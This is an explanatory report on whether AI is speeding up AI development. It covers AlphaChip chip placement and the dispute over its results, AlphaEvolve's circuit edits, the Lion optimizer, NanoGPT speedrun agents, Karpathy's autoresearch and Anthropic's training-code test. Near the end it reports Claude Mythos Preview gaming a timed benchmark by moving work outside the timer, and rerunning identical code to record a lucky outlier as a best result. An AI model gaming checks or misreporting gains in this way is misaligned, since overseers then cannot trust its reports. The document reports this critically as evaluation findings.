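reward = −wire length − λ × congestion − γ × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wire routes are, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ set how much each counts, and the *Nature* paper uses 0.01 for both. All three quantities are quick estimates. Engineers care about the block's speed, power and area, but these are known only after the design software has placed every cell and routed the wires. Every move before the last gets a reward of zero, so the network has to learn which moves were good from the final reward alone.

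The network is a graph neural network, which is designed for data made up of things and the links between them. It describes each component with a list of numbers, which at first cover its type, size, position and connections. It then updates each link using the two components it joins, and each component using the average of its links. After several rounds, a component's numbers also reflect its surroundings. The same update rules work on any netlist, so the network can apply what it learned on one block to another.

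AlphaChip pre-trains on other chip blocks, up to 20 over 48 hours, before it lays out a new one. It can then lay out the new block in less than a second, or fine-tune on it for a few hours to get a better result. In tests by Mirhoseini and colleagues, 12 hours of fine-tuning gave better scores than 24 hours of training from scratch, and results improved as the number of pre-training blocks rose from 2 to 5 to 20.

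### The comparison with Google's engineers

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip on five TPU blocks with human engineers who used a standard commercial design tool. AlphaChip had up to six hours per block. Each pair in the table gives the engineers' result first, then AlphaChip's, and lower is always better. A signal has to arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock. "Worst delay" is how late the latest signal arrives, and "total delay" is the sum of the delays of all late signals.

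| Block | Worst delay (picoseconds) | Total delay (nanoseconds) | Power (watts) | Wire length (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 → 84 | 47.6 → 23.3 | 3.74 → 3.59 | 51.1 → 51.3 |
| 2 | 75 → 59 | 98.1 → 170 | 3.56 → 3.13 | 62.9 → 59.1 |
| 3 | 18 → 11 | 0.2 → 2.2 | 1.42 → 1.38 | 20.7 → 20.8 |
| 4 | 58 → 52 | 17.9 → 0.7 | 2.17 → 2.21 | 29.2 → 28.5 |
| 5 | 107 → 68 | 97.2 → 141 | 3.23 → 3.28 | 38.0 → 36.6 |

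AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst delay than the engineers' on all five blocks but a larger total delay on three. The paper's abstract calls the layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics, which is a bit generous for total delay. They used less power on three blocks and slightly more on two. Across all five blocks they used 3.8% less, but most of that saving came from block 2, and the saving on the other four is about 1%.

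The clearest gain was in time, as the method took six hours instead of months. Mirhoseini and colleagues expected it to save thousands of hours of human work on each new generation of chips.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its TPUs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that the TPU v5e, whose design Google finished in August 2020, contained 10 of them. The v5p, finished in September 2021, had 15, and Trillium, finished in October 2022, had 25. The paper also reports that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each generation. Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek said in 2024 that it had extended AlphaChip for its own most advanced chips.

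### The dispute over AlphaChip

In January 2022, Google released code for AlphaChip under the name Circuit Training. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, used it to try to replicate the *Nature* results and concluded that older methods did better. One of these was simulated annealing, which dates from 1983. It starts with a layout and makes many small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that help and at first accepts many that don't, so it doesn't settle too early on a layout that small changes can't improve.

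In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not run their method as described in *Nature*. The group then repeated its tests with Google's newer code and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. Both sides have a stake in the result, since Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean wrote the original paper and Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, an academic program that the paper claimed to beat.

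#### Pre-training

The most serious objection was that the 2023 study skipped pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to testing AlphaGo, the Go program, without letting it see a game. On Ariane, a small open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the quality a pre-trained one reached in six.

Cheng and colleagues replied that Google's code did not include scripts for pre-training. They also cited instructions from 2022 in which Google said that training from scratch on Ariane gave results "comparable or better" than the pre-trained ones in the paper. Goldie and colleagues maintain that the code always supported pre-training, because pre-training only means running the method on several blocks.

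In the updated study, pre-training did not make AlphaChip consistently better than simulated annealing on public designs. Google announced the release of a pre-trained version of the network in September 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Cheng and colleagues ran this version on three open-source designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing got a better score than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven. By their count, AlphaChip did better on total delay in six.

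Some version of AlphaChip had the best score in the three cases that simulated annealing lost. All three were versions of the largest design, with 324 macros and over 2.5 million standard cells. But on that design, human experts and a commercial program from the chip design software company Cadence generally got shorter wires and less delay than AlphaChip.

Pre-training did help with a difficult block of 532 macros that the group made by copying Ariane four times. Training from scratch failed on it, while Google's pre-trained network produced a usable layout. This supports Google's claim that practice matters. But the run took 189 hours, while simulated annealing took 10 hours and produced a layout with wires about 12% shorter. On the ordinary Ariane, pre-training hardly saved any time.

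#### Computing power

Goldie and colleagues also complained that the 2023 study used 26 programs to collect practice layouts instead of 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16. The updated study uses 256 programs but still eight GPUs. Cheng and colleagues justify this with a 2022 paper by Google researchers, which recommended an eight-GPU setup and found that adding more of these programs mainly made training faster. Goldie and colleagues cite a graph in the same paper in which more GPUs gave better layouts. The graph stops at eight GPUs, so it doesn't show whether 16 would do better than eight.

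AlphaChip's runs used a substantial amount of computing in total. The *Nature* runs used 16 GPUs for up to six hours, or up to 96 GPU-hours. San Diego's runs on Ariane took about 36 hours on eight GPUs of the same family, or roughly 290 GPU-hours, not counting Google's pre-training. On a larger design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of 21,500 CPU-hours, compared with 900 for simulated annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's program.

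#### Training for long enough

The 2023 study published training curves for four of its six test cases. Goldie and colleagues argued that all four runs were stopped while the network was still improving or after it had become unstable. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubled the training from the 200 rounds Google suggested to 400, and tried up to three times before calling a run a failure.

They also found that when they ran it twice on the same machine, with the same settings and random seed, one run could produce a good layout while the other failed. Google's engineers may know how to avoid this, but for an outsider it's a practical weakness. Simulated annealing gave exactly the same result every time.

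#### Old manufacturing technologies

The 2023 designs used the manufacturing generations named 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google's TPU blocks used newer ones, below 7 nanometres. Wiring congestion differs in modern chips, and Goldie and colleagues said the weights in the reward might need adjusting for the older generations. They also said the San Diego group had not supplied the netlists for its main tests despite more than ten requests.

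The updated study adds two kinds of seven-nanometre test and publishes the files. One uses Google's public version of Ariane, and the other uses an academic imitation of a seven-nanometre process. These are closer to real TPUs, but Google's Ariane file lacks the timing data for a full test, and no factory uses the academic process. Cheng and colleagues list ten criticisms of their earlier work and state that none leaves a gap. That claim is too strong, because no outsider has tested AlphaChip on the TPU blocks for which Google makes its strongest claims.

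#### Whether the score measures the right thing

AlphaChip can only learn to produce good chips if its reward tracks the qualities that engineers want. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane and checked whether the ones with better scores also did better after full processing. Between two random layouts, the score picked the one with shorter wires about 70% of the time. For worst delay and total delay, it was right about 53% and 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. (These percentages are a conversion of the correlations in the paper and ignore ties.)

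Goldie and colleagues objected to a similar test in 2023 because it covered a single old design and left out layouts with poor scores. They also argued that weak correlations are normal in machine learning. The newer test still leaves out poor layouts, which makes any correlation look weaker. But the better layouts it keeps are the ones AlphaChip has to choose between late in training.

The results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor with 220 macros, on the academic seven-nanometre process show what can go wrong. Lower figures are again better.

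| Method | Score | Wire length (metres) | Total delay (nanoseconds) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.27 | 425 | 10 hours |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.908 | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58 hours |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.52 | 357 | Under 12 hours |

The human layout has by far the worst score but produces the best chip. The score penalizes its density and congestion, but the design software still routed the wires. A system trained on this score will avoid such layouts, however much computing power it gets.

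#### Other baselines

One criticism of AlphaChip, that it benefits from a rough layout made by commercial software, now has less support. Before AlphaChip starts, a program groups the standard cells into clusters, and it can use this layout to do so. The 2023 study found that using the layout shortened AlphaChip's wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues responded by testing a TPU block without the layout and found no real difference. Cheng and colleagues also found little difference in their updated study.

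They also disagree about comparisons with commercial programs. Goldie and colleagues call it unfair to compare AlphaChip with software released years later, whose makers could have borrowed from AlphaChip's method. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested the 2019 and 2020 versions of Cadence's program on Ariane. Both versions produced shorter wires than AlphaChip, but more total delay.

Google's best evidence is a May 2020 test on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also ranked first more often than the human experts did. The test was well designed and used the chips that matter to Google, but Google ran it internally. Goldie and colleagues say the software licences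 forbid public comparisons, so nobody else can examine the results.

#### The accusations of misconduct

Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, went further than the San Diego group in a November 2024 review of the evidence in *Communications of the ACM*. He alleged cherry-picking and misreporting in the *Nature* paper and said that test data had probably leaked into training. He also suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts in its TPUs to support its own research.

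Goldie and colleagues reply that Markov gives no evidence for any of this. They say that Google would not risk a multibillion-dollar chip programme for a paper, and that they took a long time to win the TPU team's trust even after AlphaChip's results surpassed human experts'. They also accuse Markov of failing to disclose that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he co-wrote one of the studies he reviewed. Google employees wrote that study in 2022 and reported that simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. According to Goldie and colleagues, a Google committee refused to release it because the experiments didn't support its claims.

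*Nature* opened an investigation in 2023 and had the paper reviewed a second time. An editor told the authors in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting", and in September the journal published an addendum with more detail on the method. The outcome counts against the accusations of misconduct, but only experiments can show whether AlphaChip beats simulated annealing on other people's chips.

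### Where the dispute stands

Cheng and colleagues write that, as of November 2025, no outside group had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* claims. Goldie and colleagues say that another team at Google reproduced the results before the code's release. Outside groups have reproduced San Diego's results for simulated annealing, but this confirms only the simulated annealing half of the comparison.

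*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip from within machine learning. It argues that AlphaChip needs too many practice layouts, and that a system should learn what makes a good layout from the work of human experts. That would address the weakness in AlphaChip's score. The title suggests that expert-level placement has not yet been achieved.

On public designs, the evidence is fairly strong that a well-tuned older method matches or beats AlphaChip with a fraction of the compute. On TPUs, all the evidence comes from Google and favours AlphaChip. These findings can both be true, because Google has a large private collection of similar blocks to pre-train AlphaChip on. The Decoder reports that Google recommends pre-training on a user's own blocks rather than relying on the public version. Cheng and colleagues tried pre-training on mirrored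 and shifted copies of a single design and got worse results than with Google's public version, but such copies are a poor substitute for 20 different TPU blocks.

For the feedback loop, the size of the gain matters more than which method wins. If a whole TPU used 3.8% less power, as the five blocks in *Nature* did, and electricity were the only limit on how many chips Google could run, Google could run 3.9% more of them. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that increase equals about 13 days of ordinary progress. Without block 2, the gain falls to about three days. These estimates are generous because a data centre also needs electricity for memory, networks and cooling, but they put the gain from better placement in the same range as the gain from AlphaEvolve's kernel.

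Faster placement might improve chips more than better placement. Mirhoseini and colleagues point out that designers could not try many chip architectures while each one took months to lay out properly. If designers can get a decent layout in hours, they can compare more architectures, and a better architecture can improve a chip much more than rearranging its memories. The researchers present this as an opportunity but do not measure it.

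AlphaChip also lacks one of the links in a recursive loop. Better TPUs may help Google train a better Gemini, but a better Gemini doesn't improve AlphaChip, because AlphaChip's network can only place macros. AlphaEvolve could provide that link because it uses a Gemini model to propose changes.

### AlphaEvolve's edits to TPU circuits

Engineers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, and software called a synthesis tool turns the description into logic gates. Improving the description by hand can take experts months. Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit and asked for a version that did the same job with less area and power. Google's engineers had already optimized this code heavily.

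AlphaEvolve found a simple change to a TPU circuit that removed unnecessary bits. Google DeepMind doesn't describe the circuit further, but a hypothetical adder shows how bits can be unnecessary. The sum of two 8-bit numbers never needs more than 9 bits, so if a circuit reserves 12, the other three take up area and power without affecting the answer. The TPU's designers confirmed that the change was correct, and Google put it into an upcoming chip.

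Google DeepMind acknowledges that the synthesis tools found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have had the saving without AlphaEvolve. This makes the result a very weak example of AI improving the hardware that trains AI. An early fix can still be useful because it gives engineers cleaner code to work with. Google DeepMind presents the result mainly as a demonstration that AlphaEvolve can edit circuits in the language that hardware engineers use.

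In May 2026, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, made the bigger claim that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. He called this the latest example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Removing spare bits doesn't seem counterintuitive, so he probably meant a different circuit, but Google DeepMind doesn't identify it.

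The announcement gives no figures for the circuit's area, power or speed, or for its share of the chip, which limits the possible saving just as a kernel's share of a training run does. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether the synthesis tools or another conventional program could also have found the new circuit. Dean's remark is good evidence that Google's chip designers take AlphaEvolve seriously, since a faulty circuit in a finished chip is very expensive to fix, but it isn't evidence of a large gain.

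### AI tools at other companies

Chip designers elsewhere increasingly get AI through the software they already buy. In February 2026, Cadence announced ChipStack, which it calls an "AI Super Agent" for designing chips and checking that they work. Siemens has added AI agents to Questa One, its product for this purpose. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites both announcements, along with new benchmarks that test whether language models can write Verilog and fix bugs in real hardware projects.

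Such tools may speed up the design of many chips, including AI accelerators, but they are available to every customer. A company announcing a product also has a reason to overstate what it can do, so the benchmarks will be better evidence of whether the agents can do an engineer's work.

AI can also help with chip manufacturing. Substrate, a semiconductor manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to speed up the software that simulates how light prints a circuit onto silicon. Google DeepMind reports a "multi-fold" increase in speed, which lets Substrate run much larger simulations, but it doesn't claim that the company now makes chips any sooner.

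### The length of the hardware loop

A design change can't be used until the rest of the chip is finished. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) wrote in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that chips take years to design, which forces designers to guess what to optimize for. AlphaChip can cut placement from months to hours, but if placement takes three months of a three-year project, eliminating it would save only about 8% of the time. The saving may be even smaller if other teams are working on other parts of the chip during those months.

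After a chip is designed, it still has to be manufactured and installed. Google finished Trillium's design in October 2022. In November 2024, Goldie and colleagues still described it as Google's latest public TPU, so the AI-made layouts in the newest TPU available to outsiders were at least two years old. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes about three months, so a company could train eight in a row in that time. Google also has to install a new chip in large numbers before it can help much with training.

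Design work on successive chips overlaps, so improved chips can arrive more often than this. Google finished the v5e, the v5p and Trillium about 13 months apart. But overlap doesn't shorten the delay between a model proposing a design change and a newer model being trained on the resulting chip. The Gemini models that proposed AlphaEvolve's first circuit edit date from May 2025 or earlier, so any model trained on the chip with that edit will be several generations newer.

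This delay greatly weakens a feedback loop through hardware. Suppose AI makes a chip 10% faster than it would otherwise have been, and three years pass between one model's design work and the design work of a model trained on that chip. If each cycle brings the same gain, the loop adds about 3.2% a year to chip speed. A company that cuts training time by 1% every three months, and uses each improvement immediately, makes training about 4.1% faster each year.

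## Has AI found better training methods, or only faster code?

Faster code can only bring a chip closer to its maximum speed. Better training methods reach the same result with fewer operations, and there is no comparable known limit on how far they can reduce that number.

Better training methods and faster code both contributed to the 700-fold fall since 2019 in the time needed to match GPT-2. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, cites estimates that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to between 27 and 41 over seven years. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 must come from doing the operations faster. Code probably contributed so much because programs in 2019 used the chips inefficiently, and nobody can make that gain twice on the same chip.

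### Lion, an optimizer found by evolution

Researchers automated part of the search for better training recipes before language models could do it. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an evolutionary search at Google that produced a new optimizer called Lion.

It started from AdamW, the standard optimizer. For every parameter, training calculates a gradient, which shows how the error would change if that parameter changed. AdamW keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient (called momentum) and one of its square, and uses the second to even out the size of the steps.

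The search started with AdamW written as a short program and randomly inserted, deleted or altered one line at a time, drawing on 45 common mathematical functions. The system scored a candidate by training a small model with it, which took up to 20 minutes on one TPU. A single search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about 90% of them did the same calculation as an earlier one, so the system only had to test 20,000 to 30,000. The searches used about 3,000 TPU-days in total. Evolution was necessary, because the best of two million purely random programs was still much worse than AdamW.

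An optimizer that works well on a small model can fail on a large one. Chen and colleagues wanted optimizers for models that needed over 10,000 times as much computing as their tests, so they tried promising candidates on tests 10 times and then 100 times larger. In about half of 50 searches, the candidates soon started doing worse on a larger test while their scores on the small one kept rising.

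The winning program still contained useless steps, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, which the researchers removed by hand. With g for the gradient and m for the momentum, the rule that remained is

direction = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

new m = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

Lion then moves the parameter by a fixed amount against this direction. A separate, standard term also shrinks the parameter slightly. Suppose the momentum m is 0.02 and a new batch gives a gradient of −0.3. The weighted sum is 0.018 − 0.03, or −0.012, so the direction is −1 and the parameter goes up. The momentum falls only to 0.0168, so the unusual batch reverses one step but hardly affects the next ones.

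Lion stores one average per parameter instead of two, which reduced the number of TPUs needed for one image model from 16 to 8. Chen and colleagues also report that Lion cut the computing needed for training by a factor of up to 5 for image recognition, 2.3 for image generation and 2 for small language models. The factor of 5 comes from comparing a model trained with Lion to a larger one trained with AdamW. On the standard version of the same image test, the factor was 3.

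The gain shrank in the experiment most like the training of a modern language model, which used a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens and models of up to 7.5 billion parameters. Models trained with Lion predicted text no better at any point in training than those trained with Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer. They did slightly better on a set of language tasks. The largest model trained with Lion averaged 61.7 on understanding and 24.7 on generation, compared with 61.3 and 24.1 for the one trained with Adafactor.

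Later surveys are cautious too. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) calls Lion's results "superior or comparable" to those of AdamW's family, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that optimizers discovered on small tasks need especially careful testing at larger sizes. Google did use Lion in production, for the model that predicts which search ads people will click. So automated search had found a useful new training method by 2023, but not one that clearly made large language models cheaper to train.

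### Repeating what people had found

Language-model agents can edit the whole training recipe, and the NanoGPT speedrun has become the main test of how well they do it. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, originally with 124 million parameters, as fast as possible on eight H100s. A run ends when the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls to 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

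Contestants may change both the training method and the code, so a faster time can come from either or both. The best-known invention is Muon, an optimizer that people devised for the third record. It was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could repeat this progress. Each of 19 tasks gave an agent the program behind one record and asked it to match the next. The score was the share of the human gain that the agent recovered:

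(old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cut it to 9.5, the agent scored 25%. The researchers made 6,840 runs, averaging about ten hours each, with four models from early 2025.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human gains on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% when it got pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the improvement to the program. It did best, at 46%, when it also got a description in words and a short paper. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because its attempts to follow the hint introduced bugs.

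Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build on its own earlier programs, with all the hints. It recovered about 60% of the first human gain, 20% of the second and none of the third. A feedback loop needs improvements that build on each other, and these agents could not produce them even when the hints described the next improvement. But the models are old, and newer ones have done much better.

### New records by agents

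By April 2026, the speedrun's official history credited AI agents with four records, each together with a person. METR classified the changes:

| Record | Agent | What it changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | How the chips share the work, and how strongly some shortcuts between layers count | Code and architecture |
| 60 | Locus | A fused kernel for calculating the loss | Code |
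| 69 | Aster | How kernels read and write memory | Code |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts early in training | Settings and data order |

Two of the four records come from faster code alone. METR judged all four ideas to be fairly shallow and borrowed or adapted from earlier work, but noted that most recent human records look similar. Station also found that the compiled program ignored one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. Nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

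In July, METR (2026) published an experiment with known costs. Six agents, each with a different model, started from record 78 (85.56 seconds). Each had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. When METR timed the results again, the apparent progress of the two oldest models turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 had cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

Opus got most of its gain from changes to the training recipe. It shortened the training schedule by 60 steps and spent a larger share of the steps on long texts. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings, but the speedrun's maintainer was most impressed by its rewrite of the data-loading code. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, and these accounted for 60% of Opus's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected the others mostly because they were too closely fitted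 to the contest. One, for example, stopped updating part of the model when the loss had almost reached the target. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which is less useful for other models.

From interviews and an AI review of the records, METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each 1%. At that rate, Opus's 1.5% would have cost about $3,750 in human labour, well under the $10,000 budget. By this estimate, Opus was competitive with a person up to about $3,300 of spending, but beyond that a person would have achieved more with the same money. The comparison depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. If each 1% costs $10,000 in human labour, Opus was cheaper throughout. METR also says its set-up wasted money, with experiments making up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

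### A contest that ignores faster code

A newer version of the speedrun mostly separates better training recipes from faster code. It counts training steps instead of seconds, so a faster kernel doesn't improve the score. Contestants may only change parts related to the optimizer (Bakouch 2026, *the era of (auto) research*). The company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on this task in 153 autonomous runs, each using eight H200 GPUs and no internet access (*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, August 2026).

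The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. In its best run, which took almost nine days, Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps. This was 17% fewer than at the start and closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920. People wrote the rules and the test, and after a day they chose the most promising runs to continue, but they did not suggest improvements.

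This is good evidence that agents can find better training methods, at least if rediscovering known methods counts. The best recipes limited the size of updates, kept the learning rate high for longer and averaged the parameters near the end of training. All of these resemble published methods. Prime Intellect saw no fundamentally new method in any run and could not tell whether this was because of the contest or the models.

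The 17% is much larger than the 1.5% in METR's experiment, but the tasks were very different. Prime Intellect's agents began with a fairly ordinary recipe and knew that a better one existed, while METR's had to improve on a program that people, with some help from agents, had been improving for almost two years. Fable 5 and Opus 5 are also newer than the models METR tested. Prime Intellect mentions a third test, NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents given about 2.7 days each recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

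### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple tool that lets an agent improve a training program overnight. It has three files, according to Garry's List. The first prepares the data and stays fixed. The second has about 630 lines of code for the model, optimizer and training loop, and the agent may edit all of it. A person writes the research instructions in the third. The agent makes a change, trains for up to five minutes and keeps the change if the loss on separate test data improves.

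Karpathy ran the agent for about two days on a small model from nanochat, his project for training a GPT-2-level model cheaply. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Karpathy then applied them all to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. The time to reach GPT-2's level fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the 11% gain on nanochat equals about 38 days of ordinary progress, while AlphaEvolve's cut in Gemini's training time equals 3.3 days. But nanochat is a small project, and specialists at a large company had not spent years improving its recipe. The result still surprised Karpathy, who had considered nanochat well tuned.

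Most of the known changes are adjustments or repairs. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) reports that the agent found that the attention calculation lacked a scaling factor and that one group of parameters had no regularization, a standard way to keep parameters from growing too large. In another public run, the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. It halved the batch size, raised some learning rates and shortened the stretch of text available to some layers. It also made a small change to the architecture by making the model slightly deeper.

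Others soon tried the method. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, let it run overnight on a model for internal company data and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments (Fortune, 2026). That gain was in the model's performance, not its training speed.

*Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that some autoresearch gains from one session did not recur in the next, and that Karpathy called them "fragile". As with kernel timings, some of the hundreds of changes will look good by luck. Karpathy's test on a larger model was therefore an important check on the 20 changes as a group, though a few may still contribute nothing.

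### Why recipes are harder to search

A kernel's correct output is known, and a program can time the kernel in a fraction of a second. A new training recipe produces a different model, so the only way to find out whether the recipe is better is to train that model.

Even then, the result depends partly on chance, because each run starts from different random parameters. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if eight runs had an average loss below 3.27859, slightly under the target of 3.28. It chose this margin so that a recipe would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries, which implies that the loss of a single run typically varies by about 0.0013. To detect a real difference of 0.001 between two recipes with the same confidence, an agent needs about 30 runs of each, and four times as many if the difference is half as large. Agents can reduce the noise by starting both recipes from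 the same random parameters, which several of them discovered on their own.

Tests that use less compute than training can be misleading. Muon is meant to change a weight matrix by the same amount in every direction, but because it uses a quick approximation, the actual changes range from 0.68 to 1.13 times the intended size. In a simulation, the AI model Kimi K3 found settings that narrowed this range to between 0.9991 and 1.0009. When it trained a model with these settings, the loss was slightly worse, at 3.28895 instead of 3.28684.

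Changes to a training recipe also affect each other. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made the model being trained worse separately but better together. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting after other parts of the recipe had changed. Prime Intellect found that the models mostly had similar ideas, but the best models tested their ideas more carefully and were more willing to retest them.

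Each of these experiments took minutes, but METR notes that for a frontier model, researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they can accurately measure a change's effect. An agent that succeeds once in 35 attempts, as Karpathy's did, can't test every idea at that scale. It has to use small models, and its discoveries may not carry over to larger ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up work that is cheap to check, such as making inference faster, more than the design of new architectures.

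### From small models to large ones

Karpathy's test is encouraging, but its scale was small. If his eight GPUs ran at half their theoretical speed, the faster 1.80-hour run took about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training Grok 4 took about 20 million times as many.

Short experiments also favour changes that help early in training. The first improvement in the 83-experiment run was halving the batch size, which helped because the model could take more steps in five minutes. A run that lasts for months already has plenty of steps and may do better with large batches, which are easier to spread over thousands of chips.

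Muon shows that a discovery from a tiny model can be useful in a very large one. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that most past progress came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues explain what this could mean with two simple formulas. Let C be a model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is

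C = A × T

so a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. In an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T

and the algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to take advantage of it. Suppose that A and T are both 10, which gives a capability of 100. Doubling A does nothing, because T is still 10. But with T at 20, the same improvement raises capability from 200 to 400. An agent that tested the new algorithm only at the smaller scale would throw it away.

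The second formula is deliberately extreme. Researchers may also have found so many methods for large models because they were building larger models every year. If computing power had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found other methods. Still, an agent that works only on small models can keep changes that don't help a large model, as may have happened with Lion, and can miss the changes that would help it most.

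Little evidence so far suggests that agents have sped up the public search for better methods. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined whether discovery in several fields had sped up since January 2026. According to the summary reprinted by Human Progress, it found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software security flaws and some acceleration in mathematics, but no dramatic acceleration in optimizations. METR considers it quite plausible that AI companies are making discoveries they don't disclose.

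The agents made all the discoveries described here on small models, and none comes with evidence that a company has used it to train a frontier model. Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark about recursive self-improvement and Gemini 4 could equally refer to changes in the training recipe or to faster code.

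## Do better models find larger savings?

A feedback loop requires each new model to be better than the last at finding savings. The results so far can't show whether this happens, because they differ in more than the model used. AlphaEvolve's 23% and autoresearch's 11% came from different models, but also from optimizing different programs, one of which probably had much more room for improvement. A fair comparison would require giving several models the same task.

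### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test the company gives every new Claude model. The model gets code that trains a small language model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites and times the code. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (its report on the models' abilities and risks), the training runs on ordinary processors, without an accelerator. An expert's reference solution is four times as fast as the starting code, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach that speed.

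| Who did the task | Date | Average speed-up | Running time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 1.9 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3.0 | 33% |
| Skilled human, 4–8 hours | – | 4 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34 | 2.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.9 | 1.9% |

The best model's average speed-up rose 17-fold in 11 months, an increase far too large to be noise. However, Sonnet 4 generally did worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7.

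A company already using Opus 4.6's version would cut its running time by about a third by switching to Mythos Preview's. The last column makes this progress look smaller because it compares each version with the original code. Opus 4 already removed two-thirds of the original running time, and the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview removed only another 1% of it. If real training code had as much room for improvement as this code, each new model would make training much cheaper.

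Real training code has much less room for improvement. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the starting code runs at less than 2% of its achievable speed. The Google language model that ran at 72% of its chips' theoretical peak could become at most 1.4 times as fast on the same chips, no matter how good the optimizing model is. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result is not "a real-world training speedup", and it considers the comparison between models more informative than the 52-fold figure.

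Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos Preview also found a way to cheat on this task. It moved all the relevant work into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured only the lookup of a finished answer. Anthropic excluded the trials that its automatic checks flagged, and people reviewed the trials with the highest scores. But the 52 is an average over many trials, so it also depends on how well the automatic checks worked on the trials that people didn't review. Anthropic wrote, runs and scores the task, and the code isn't public.

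In a milder case from Anthropic's daily work, Mythos Preview optimized some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which timed identical code again to get a lucky result. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. This false gain of 1.4% is larger than the real 1% that AlphaEvolve saved in Gemini's training.

### Kernels and harder-to-score tasks

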